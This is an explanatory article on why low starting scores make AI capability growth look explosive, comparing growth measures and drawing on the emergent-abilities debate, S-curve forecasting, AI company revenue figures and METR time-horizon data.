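# Why Low Starting Baselines Make Capability Growth Look Explosive, and How to Compare Growth Across Domains

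## What does it mean to say that one capability is growing faster than another?

Capability growth is the change over time in how well people or machines perform a kind of task. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers usually measure it by giving successive systems the same test and comparing the scores. They do this in many domains, which are fields of tasks with their own tests, such as mathematics, software or cybersecurity. There are several reasonable ways to calculate growth from these scores, and they can give opposite answers about which of two domains is growing faster, especially when one starts close to zero.

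### One year in two invented domains

Suppose domains A and B each have a test of 100 tasks. At the start of the year, the best system in A solves 2 tasks and the best system in B solves 50. These starting scores, 2% and 50%, are the *baselines*. A year later, the best system in A solves 20 tasks and the best system in B solves 80. Which domain grew faster?

One way to compare growth is to divide the final score by the baseline. This *steepness multiple* is 20/2 = 10 for A and 80/50 = 1.6 for B. Percentage change gives the same information in another form. The formula in Eurostat's *Percentage change* (2021) divides the later number by the earlier one, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 100, which gives 900% for A and 60% for B. By either measure, A grew much faster than B.

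B is ahead when growth is measured by *percentage-point gain*, which is the final score minus the baseline. A gained 18 points and B gained 30. Jennifer LaFleur, an editor who teaches data journalism, told The Journalist's Resource (2022) that percentage change and percentage-point change "get mixed up all the time". In domain A, the percentage change is 900%, while the percentage-point change is 18 points.

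Growth can also be measured by *failure reduction*, the share of baseline failures that has disappeared by the end. A began with 98 failures and lost 18, a reduction of 18/98, or about 18%. B began with 50 and lost 30, a reduction of 60%. Physics teachers call this measure normalized gain. Richard Hake, a physicist who surveyed 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, defined it as (post − pre) / (100 − pre), where "pre" and "post" are a class's average percentages before and after the course. A class that goes from 40% to 60% has a normalized gain of 20/60, or 0.33. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) gives the usual interpretation, which is the amount students learned divided by the amount they could have learned.

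Hake favoured normalized gain because, in his data, it distinguished good teaching methods from poor ones even when classes started with very different levels of knowledge. Later work casts some doubt on that. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared normalized gain with Cohen's d, which divides the average gain by the spread of the scores, using data from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. They concluded that normalized gain is biased in favour of groups with high starting scores. Failure reduction therefore favours B, much as the multiple favours A.

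The last measure needs a little more arithmetic. The *odds* of success are successes divided by failures, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, written ln. For the two domains:

- A at the start: ln(2/98) = ln(0.0204) = −3.89
- A at the end: ln(20/80) = ln(0.25) = −1.39
- A's gain: −1.39 − (−3.89) = 2.5
- B at the start: ln(50/50) = ln(1) = 0
- B at the end: ln(80/20) = ln(4) = 1.39
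- B's gain: 1.39 − 0 = 1.39, or about 1.4

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a gain in log-odds measures the factor by which the odds increased. That factor is about 12 for A and 4 for B. Log-odds are unbounded, falling towards minus infinity as a score approaches 0% and rising towards plus infinity as it approaches 100%.

| Measure | What it counts | A (2% to 20%) | B (50% to 80%) | Faster |
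|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness multiple | Final successes per success at baseline | 10 | 1.6 | A |
| Percentage-point gain | Extra tasks solved, out of 100 | 18 | 30 | B |
| Failure reduction | Share of baseline failures removed | 18% | 60% | B |
| Log-odds gain | Improvement in the odds, on a logarithmic scale | 2.5 | 1.4 | A |

A grows faster on two of the four measures and B on the other two, and the arithmetic in the table is correct. Nobody can check a claim that A is growing faster than B without knowing which measure is meant.

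### Level, rate and acceleration

A capability's *level* is its score at a given moment, and its *rate of change* is the change in level divided by the time it took. Since A and B each had one year, the gains in the table are also yearly rates. B has the higher score on both dates, but that doesn't show which domain grew faster. It is also weak evidence of greater ability, since the test in B may be easier.

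The distinction already has practical uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the danger thresholds in AI companies' safety policies. One of Anthropic's is met if aggregate AI capabilities are advancing at double the rate the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. The paper measures such a rate with benchmark scores, on the grounds that a test can show how quickly capabilities change even if it misses some of what matters about their level. That seems right, but only if the scores track ability over the whole period. If a test is running out of hard tasks, its scores will rise more slowly even when the systems are improving as fast as before.

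*Acceleration* is an increase in the rate of change, so it takes at least three scores to detect. Suppose capability A scored 2% at the start of the year, 7% at midyear and 20% at the end. It gained 5 points in the first half and 13 in the second, so its growth accelerated when measured in percentage points. But its score multiplied by 3.5 in the first half and by about 2.9 in the second, so its growth slowed when measured as a ratio.

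### Benchmarks, floors and ceilings

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The scores in A and B are *frontier scores*, meaning the best score any system has achieved up to a given date. A frontier score can therefore stay flat but cannot fall, and the system that holds it may change from one company's to another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead fits a separate trend line for each company, and mentions the frontier as an alternative for measuring an industry-wide rate.

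Every benchmark has a *floor* and a *ceiling*, the lowest and highest scores it can give. It can't measure differences in ability beyond those limits. Two systems can both score 0% even if one can almost do the easiest task and the other is nowhere close. The floor can be above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%.

The ceiling is also not always 100%, because even a flawless system will lose marks if the answer key contains mistakes. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks for language models and used the best score yet observed on each as a stand-in for its ceiling. They call a benchmark saturated when the top five models score near that ceiling and too close together to tell apart. They found saturation in 29 of the 60. They acknowledge that, with this stand-in, leading models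 that are all stuck at a similar low score can look much like models that have saturated a benchmark. They call this stagnation, and point out that a new kind of model may break it.

Some measures of growth depend on where the ceiling is. Suppose that faulty questions cap the test in B at 90%. A system could then fix only 40 of the 50 baseline failures, so fixing 30 is a failure reduction of 75% rather than 60%. Log-odds also change if one counts only the fixable failures. The multiple and the percentage-point gain stay the same.

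AI models quickly approach the maximum score on individual tests, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach to give each model a single capability score.

### What kind of number is a score?

Whether "ten times" means anything depends on the kind of scale used. A committee of the British Association debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members ended about as far apart as they began. In response, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) gave the classic account of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which classifies them by how far their numbers can be changed without losing the information they convey. The simplest type is the nominal scale, where numbers are just labels, as on football shirts. The other types matter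 more for growth.

An *ordinal* scale ranks things without showing how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the winner was faster than the runner in second place, but not whether the winner led by a stride or by a lap. An official could relabel first, second and third as 1, 5 and 40 without losing any information, because the order would stay the same.

Temperature in Celsius is on an *interval* scale, where equal gaps represent equal differences in temperature. The step from 20 °C to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. We can therefore say that one gap is twice another, but not that one temperature is twice as hot as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero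 of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

Length is on a *ratio* scale. It has a true zero, and a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or inches. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on this kind of scale, and so is every steepness multiple.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. A model's rank on a leaderboard is ordinal, and training time and energy consumption are on ratio scales. The paper's only example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score, which a statistical model would infer from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

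Percent correct behaves like a ratio scale when it counts solved tasks, since 20 solved tasks are ten times 2 solved tasks in any units. As a measure of ability, it looks more like an ordinal scale. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table in which Stevens classed raw scores as ordinal and allowed percentage variation only on ratio scales. One reason for caution is that tasks differ in difficulty. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how models clear the easy majority of a test's questions until only a hard tail separates them. If so, equal gains in points need not be equal gains in ability, and ten points near the top of a test probably take more ability than ten points in the middle.

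Some experimental evidence supports the ordinal reading. *Position* (2025), a paper against judging AI by tests designed for humans, cites work in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ran existing models on the new versions. The models kept their ranking, but their accuracy scores changed, and the gaps between models were less dependable than their order.

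Comparisons need not rely on ranks alone. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that percentages, which are bounded at both ends, do not fit any of Stevens's types. They also argue that the type of the data depends on the question. At a reception where the hosts handed out numbered raffle tickets at the door, the winning number was 126. One guest used it as a label when she checked it against her own ticket and as a count when she remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, and both uses were valid. Stevens conceded that averages of ordinal data, though improper in strict theory, often lead to fruitful results.

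Domain A is like the raffle ticket. The number of solved tasks grew tenfold, but the test alone doesn't show that ability grew tenfold. Switching to log-odds doesn't solve this. A's gain of 2.5 in log-odds represents more ability than B's gain of 1.4 only if equal steps in log-odds are roughly equal steps in ability, and that takes evidence when the tests are different. Multiples of log-odds don't work either, because zero on that scale just means a score of 50%. B started there, so its multiple is undefined.

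### Measures with limits and measures without

Percent correct is a *bounded* measure, so a score of 50% can double only once. Task length and price are *unbounded*, with a true zero but no upper limit. If the longest task a machine can manage goes from 6 minutes to an hour, the scale allows another tenfold rise to ten hours. A price can fall from $10 to $1 and then to 10 cents. Some AI researchers therefore prefer to track a system's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

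Even an unbounded measure can be expressed in more than one way. Velleman and Wilkinson borrow an example from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who noted that recording the same process by duration or by speed can give different statistics. If a machine's time per job falls from 60 minutes to 30 and then to 20, the first improvement saves 30 minutes and the second saves only 10, so progress seems to be slowing. In jobs per hour, the machine goes from 1 to 2 to 3, which is steady progress. The multiples are the same on either measure, because the machine became 2 times as fast and then 1.5 times as fast again.

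With percent correct, the equivalent switch is from counting successes to counting failures, and it reverses which capability changed by the larger factor. A's successes grew tenfold, while B's grew by a factor of 1.6. But A's failures fell only by a factor of 1.2 (from 98% to 80%), while B's fell by a factor of 2.5. The switch changes the sign of a log-odds gain but not its size, so a comparison in log-odds comes out the same either way.

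So a multiple can be a good measure of growth for some kinds of quantity but misleading for others. When should we use one, and what should we use otherwise?

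## Why does a low starting score make growth look explosive?

Growth from a low starting score can look explosive because dividing by a small number gives a large growth rate, test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, and some tests give no credit for partly finished work. All three can affect the same chart.

### Dividing by a small baseline

Write b for the baseline and g for the percentage-point gain. The final score is b + g, so:

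steepness multiple = (b + g) / b = 1 + g/b

An 18-point gain multiplies a starting score of 1% by 19, 2% by 10, 10% by 2.8, and 80% by about 1.2. In each case, the system solves 18 more tasks out of 100.

Because scores can't exceed 100%, a score that starts at b can grow by a factor of at most 100%/b. That limit was 50 for domain A, which started at 2%, and 2 for domain B, which started at 50%. Once A's system had solved five tasks, its score had grown by a factor of 2.5, which B's system couldn't match even with a perfect score.

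The growth multiple is undefined when the baseline is zero. Analysts can avoid this by starting from the first score above zero, but then the result depends largely on the starting date. If yearly scores run 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%, growth to the final year is 20-fold from the second year and 4-fold from the third. A single lucky answer at baseline can also halve the multiple by turning 1 solved task into 2.

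### The bottom of an S-curve

Scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Early on, most tasks are far out of reach, so an improvement in ability turns few failures into successes. Near the end there are few failures left to fix. The simplest description of this pattern is the logistic curve. Let p be the score as a fraction, t the time in years and k a constant for how fast the domain is improving:

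dp/dt = k · p · (1 − p)

The left side is the speed at which the score rises, and it is highest at p = 0.5. Multiples depend on *relative growth*, which is that speed as a fraction of the current score. To get it, divide both sides by p:

(dp/dt) / p = k · (1 − p)

The score's relative growth rate is 0.99k at a score of 1%, 0.5k at 50% and 0.1k at 90%. It falls as the score rises, even though k never changes. The failure rate, by contrast, shrinks at a relative rate of k · p, which is highest when the score is near 100%.

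Measuring growth in log-odds removes the effect. On a logistic curve, dp/dt = kp(1 − p), and the derivative of ln(p/(1 − p)) with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)). The product of the two is k, so log-odds rise by k every year from any starting score.

If k is 3 in four domains, each gains 3 log-odds in a year, which multiplies its odds of success by e³, or about 20. One domain starts at 10%, so its odds are 10/90, or about 0.11. A year later its odds are 2.23, and its score is 2.23/3.23, or 69%.

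| Start | End | Steepness multiple | Percentage-point gain | Failure reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 17 | 16 | 16% |
| 10% | 69% | 6.9 | 59 | 66% |
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 45 | 91% |
| 80% | 99% | 1.2 | 19 | 94% |

These domains improve equally fast by construction. Yet the one that starts at 1% has by far the largest multiple, the one at 10% gains the most points, and the one at 80% has the largest proportional drop in failures.

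Growth within a single domain can be just as confusing. A score that starts at 1% and gains 3 log-odds a year rises to 17%, then 80%, then 99%. Its yearly multiples are about 17, 4.8 and 1.2, so someone tracking only multiples would report a sharp slowdown. Someone tracking percentage points would see gains of about 16, 63 and 18, and report that growth sped up and then slowed down. All of this assumes that real scores follow a logistic curve, which is hard to tell from the early part of the curve.

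### When every step has to succeed

Many tests give credit only for a finished task. Suppose a system must get all 20 steps of a task right and has the same chance r of succeeding at each one. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the task is r²⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, reliability per step grows by a factor of 1.24, while the score on the whole task grows by a factor of about 70. The task score is r^20, so any growth factor in per-step reliability is raised to the 20th power in the task score. A domain with single-step tasks and a domain with 20-step tasks could therefore improve identically in per-step reliability and still show very different growth multiples in their scores.

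Log-odds don't correct for the way errors compound over a task's steps. When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99%, it gains 3.2 in log-odds, but the task score gains 6.0. To compare growth fairly, we would need to know how many steps the tasks have and whether a system can notice a mistake and go back. The formula assumes that it can't, so it probably understates the scores of systems that check their own work.

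### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

AI researchers have debated this effect at length, though mostly for growth with model size rather than over time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

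*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives a typical example. On one benchmark, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The step from 1% to 8% took only about one doubling of model size, while the step from 8% to 80% took nearly four. If the 1% score can be trusted, log-odds rose faster in the first step, by about 1.9 per doubling compared with 1.0 in the second, even though the second step looks more sudden.

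In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They started from the formula for all-or-nothing tasks, replacing steps with tokens (the fragments of text a language model produces one at a time). Even if the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting a whole string of tokens right can rise sharply.

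Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, accuracy on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, the improvement was smooth.

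They also wrote more test problems, because a small test can't detect low accuracy. A model that gets one problem in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times in ten. With the extra problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that another researcher had labelled by hand. One was exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right. The other was multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched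 to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

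A multiple-choice question has no chain of steps, so r²⁰ can't be the whole explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general one, in which a benchmark measures how often some hidden continuous score is above a threshold. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and the pass mark is three standard deviations above the average answer. About 0.13% of answers pass. If the average then rises by one standard deviation three times, the pass rate goes to 2.3%, then 16%, then 50%. These equal improvements in quality multiply the pass rate by about 17, 7 and 3.

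Later work supported part of this argument but disputed that it covers every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, models trained in the same way from different random starting points can fall into two groups, one much better at the task than the other. The average over many models may then rise gradually even if each model jumps.

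Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), related abilities to how well a model predicts text rather than to its size. They found a tipping point that remained even with continuous metrics. Lu and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, were more sceptical of emergence and attributed the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and the use of examples in the prompt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length.

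*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the reported cases, citing sharp transitions in continuous measures during single training runs. These transitions are good evidence that real jumps happen, but weaker evidence about charts of frontier scores, where each point may come from a different model and a different company. Schaeffer and his co-authors also cautioned that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

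A steep rise in a pass/fail score doesn't show that the underlying ability changed abruptly. To check whether it did, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible, separating easy tasks from hard ones, and varying the prompts.

The pass/fail score is still useful. An addition with one wrong digit is wrong, and a 20-step job that fails at step 19 may be worth nothing to the customer. If finished jobs are what matter, a rise from 1% to 82% is a very large change, though it is not a 70-fold change in reliability.

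### Quantities that compound

A multiple is the right measure when a quantity has a true zero, has no ceiling nearby and grows by compounding, which means that each increase is proportional to what is already there. If x is the quantity and r its growth rate, then:

dx/dt = r · x, so (dx/dt) / x = r

Unlike the logistic equation, this one has no (1 − p) term, so relative growth is r at every level. The yearly multiple is eʳ whether x starts at 1 or at 1,000, so a low start gives no advantage. But in absolute terms, the larger of two quantities with the same r always appears to be growing faster.

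Company revenue can behave like this for years at a time. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to the company's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The yearly increases of $4 billion and then at least $14 billion look like a sharp acceleration, but the multiples were 3 and about 3.3. Friar, who was making a case for her company's business model, says growth compounds because revenue pays for computing power, which allows better models and more customers, who bring in more revenue. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimated growth of 3.2 times a year and, by assuming a constant multiple, projected more than $20 billion by the end of the year, which matches Friar's figure.

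### Did Anthropic only grow from a low base?

People often dismiss a large growth multiple because it started from a low base. The revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI are a good test of this objection. Both companies report a *run rate*, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying the latest month by 12 (Willison, 2026).

In 2025, Anthropic's run rate grew about ninefold, from about $1 billion to about $9 billion, while OpenAI's grew a little more than threefold, from $6 billion to more than $20 billion. But OpenAI added more than $14 billion and Anthropic only about $8 billion. Which company grew faster therefore depends on the measure, as it did for domains A and B.

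Anthropic's growth multiple was not just a side effect of being small. If the company had really been adding about $8 billion a year, its run rate would have reached about $17 billion at the end of 2026, only 1.9 times its level a year earlier. Willison quotes Anthropic as reporting more than $30 billion on 6 April 2026. In May the figure passed $47 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it raised new funding. The run rate had grown more than fivefold in about five months, from a baseline that was no longer low.

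OpenAI grew from $6 billion to $20 billion in a year. Anthropic started higher, at $9 billion, and grew by the same factor, 3.3, to $30 billion in just over three months.

Anthropic's run rates deserve some suspicion because they come from internal data that outsiders have not verified (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). But the quarterly accounts are broadly consistent with them. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second. Four quarters at the second-quarter level would total about $46 billion, close to the run rate announced in May.

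Growth slowed after that. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up about 47% from the previous quarter, when revenue had grown about 144%. The larger base doesn't explain all of the slowdown, because the increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. October was stronger, with the run rate rising by $10 billion to $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. It's too early to say whether the slow quarter was the start of a levelling-off.

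The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the same quarter, too close to Anthropic's 47% to say which grew faster. In dollars, OpenAI added roughly $3.3 billion, less than Anthropic, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had added more.

Differences in accounting also distort the dollar comparison. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This makes Anthropic's dollar gains look larger than they would under OpenAI's rules. The multiples don't change if the same proportion of sales goes through partners at the start and at the end, because both totals are then inflated by the same factor.

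For revenue, the "low base" objection is a prediction that later figures can refute, as they did for Anthropic in early 2026. For a test score, we don't need to wait for later figures, because the score can't exceed 100%. A domain that has risen from 1% to 17% can at most multiply its score by about 6 on the same test, so it can't repeat its 17-fold rise, however fast its systems improve.

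## Can the early part of a curve show whether growth will continue or level off?

The early part of a curve usually can't show whether growth will continue or level off. A logistic curve eventually levels off, but at first it is almost identical to an exponential curve, which grows without limit, and ordinary measurement error hides the difference. Forecasters who chose one anyway have both overestimated and underestimated later growth. Three recent cases from AI have run long enough to check.

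### Two curves that start out the same

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% nearly matches an exponential curve at very low scores. When the logistic score is p, that exponential equals p/(1 − p), which is the odds of success. On a logistic curve, these odds grow by a constant factor each year.

| Logistic curve | Matching exponential |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
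| 50% | 100% |

At a score of 5%, the gap between the exponential and logistic curves is about a quarter of a percentage point, or a twentieth of the score. On a test of 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves a 5% score by about two points. The test would need more than 27,000 tasks for the gap to be twice the typical chance error. By the time the logistic curve reaches 50%, the exponential has reached 100%.

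Telling the two curves apart is harder in practice because nobody knows the matching exponential in advance. People estimate both curves from the same few scores, and a slightly slower exponential can account for much of the early bend.

### Why the ceiling can't be estimated before the bend

For a percentage score we at least know that the ceiling is 100% or a little less. For other quantities, such as the length of task a machine can complete, the ceiling is unknown and has to come from the data. If y is the quantity, L its ceiling and k its early growth rate, the logistic equation becomes:

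dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and L has almost no effect on growth. If y is 1, a ceiling of 100 gives a relative growth rate of 0.99k and a ceiling of 1,000 gives 0.999k. To tell these ceilings apart, one would have to measure the growth rate to within 1%.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect early data on a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, may not show where it will level off. The paper describes a curve that is exactly exponential until it is halfway to its ceiling and then slows. Curves of this kind that differ only in their ceilings are identical until the one with the lowest ceiling starts to slow, so no number of earlier measurements could separate them. A forecaster could still estimate the ceiling by assuming that the curve is logistic, the most common type of sigmoid, but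 the information about the ceiling would then come from that assumption rather than the data.

The assumption doesn't help much when the data are noisy. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated noisy points from a true S-curve and refitted an S-curve as more points arrived. The fit was very bad in the early phase and still wrong in the middle, even with more than 40 points. It matched the true curve only once the data began to level off.

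Modis (1994) reports in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* that he and Alain Debecker fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

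The rule applies only once the data have reached the inflection point, which on a logistic curve is at exactly half the ceiling. It also assumes that the process is logistic, as the simulated data were.

Fitted S-curves tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that all fitting programs have this bias, because the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. He usually makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

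Sandberg and colleagues found a related bias in estimates of the *inflection point*, when growth starts to slow. They simulated an epidemic and fitted a logistic curve at successive dates. Until the real inflection point, the estimated one moved later as the forecast date did, so the epidemic always seemed about to slow down.

Forecasts of "peak oil" have also repeatedly been too early. In 1956 the geologist Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have been announcing an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and his co-authors wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. They accept that later waves and government failures explain some such errors, but the predictions were consistently too low.

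### Exponential curves that run past 100%

People who fit exponentials make the opposite mistake. In *The Shape of the Thing*, Mollick (2026) wrote that AI abilities were improving exponentially and charted progress on four tests, with an exponential curve fitted to each chart. All four tests give percentage scores, which cannot exceed 100%.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post written in reply, extrapolated these curves. On GDPval, industry experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the AI does at least as well. Mollick's GDPval curve was based on only five points and doubled every 237 days. It gave a score of 87% for 5 March 2026, compared with the 83% that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 actually scored, and would pass 100% around 21 April.

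The curve for Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, was also due to reach the ceiling in April. The curve for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, had reached it at the end of 2025. On the chart, that curve was flat from then on and lay above the actual scores of the latest eight models. Only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, left room for further growth. No model had reached 40% on it, and its curve would hit 100% in early 2027, according to the reply's estimate by eye.

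The curves for GDPval and Pencil Puzzle Bench were therefore certain to fail within weeks if read as forecasts of test scores. Mollick didn't offer them as such, since his post says that gains show few signs of slowing "at least until they reach the top possible score on the test". According to the reply, he had also written on X that the improvement was "technically" logistic. His main fault was leaving this out of the newsletter, where the word "exponential" and the fitted curves suggest a stronger claim than the scores can support.

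The reply goes too far the other way. It treats the S-shape of the scores as evidence against exponential improvement in AI, and says logistic growth means AI will improve more slowly and then plateau. The first claim is right about the scores, but a test score must flatten near 100% even if the systems taking the test are improving as fast as ever.

On GDPval, for example, the reply describes a slowdown from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, when the score rose 12 percentage points, less than in any earlier step on the chart. But that rise, from about 71% to 83%, removed roughly two-fifths of the remaining failures. Whether that is slow depends on whether progress is measured in points gained or failures removed. It also depends on how much time passed between the models, which a model-to-model comparison leaves out.

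Mollick was still using the word "exponential" in June 2026, when *The twilight of the chatbots* described the best freely downloadable models as "climbing up an exponential improvement curve" behind the American leaders. That may accurately describe how the models' abilities are growing, but curves fitted to percentages can't establish it.

### A bend dated to June 2025

Time horizons, the length of task a system can complete, are a better test of exponential growth because they have no fixed maximum. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them at a 50% success rate and reported that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

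Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's own data supported levelling off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They used least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest average squared error. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had also tried a sigmoid and placed the inflection point far in the future.

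The sigmoid matched the data well, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the time horizon itself, so a miss of 20 minutes counts the same for any model, and early models with horizons of seconds or a few minutes hardly affect the fit. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which means a miss by a factor of two counts the same for any model. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and the researchers judged both curves on the data used to fit them.

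Only three of the 15 models (Grok-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max) came out after the supposed inflection, so the claim that growth had already begun to slow rested largely on them. An inflection date five months before the last data point is also what we would expect from the bias Sandberg and colleagues describe, although that bias doesn't prove that any particular estimate is wrong.

Later measurements count against the logistic fit. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5's time horizon, its ceiling must be less than twice that horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes. With that estimate, the ceiling would be at most about seven hours.

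Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, the same month as the sigmoid paper, and has a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). That is 3.4 times GPT-5's time horizon, but under the sigmoid it would be less than 2 times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 12-hour result is better evidence.

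The exponential also predicted too little growth. With a doubling time of seven months, it predicted that horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they grew by more than that. The curve that levels off clearly missed by more, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

### If progress is a stack of S-curves

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which treats capability as the product of two technologies, each following its own sigmoid. The technologies are the base language model and reasoning, which is extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Fitting the proposed model to METR's data puts the inflection point of the base-model sigmoid at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning sigmoid at 6 June 2026. Later measurements have not settled whether the proposed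 model is correct.

If two technologies each improve by 30% a year and their effects multiply, the total grows by 69% a year (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). If one stops improving, growth drops to 30%, and it ends when the other stops too. But a new technology can keep the total rising as an old one stops improving, and the combined curve may look like a single exponential.

On this view, exponential progress lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. Ge and colleagues grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but say there is no guarantee that they will continue. Modis would probably start from a different assumption. When he showed marketers his forecasts, they would ask what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He would ask how often that had happened during the period the data covered. They always said many times, so he told them the trend already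 included such launches.

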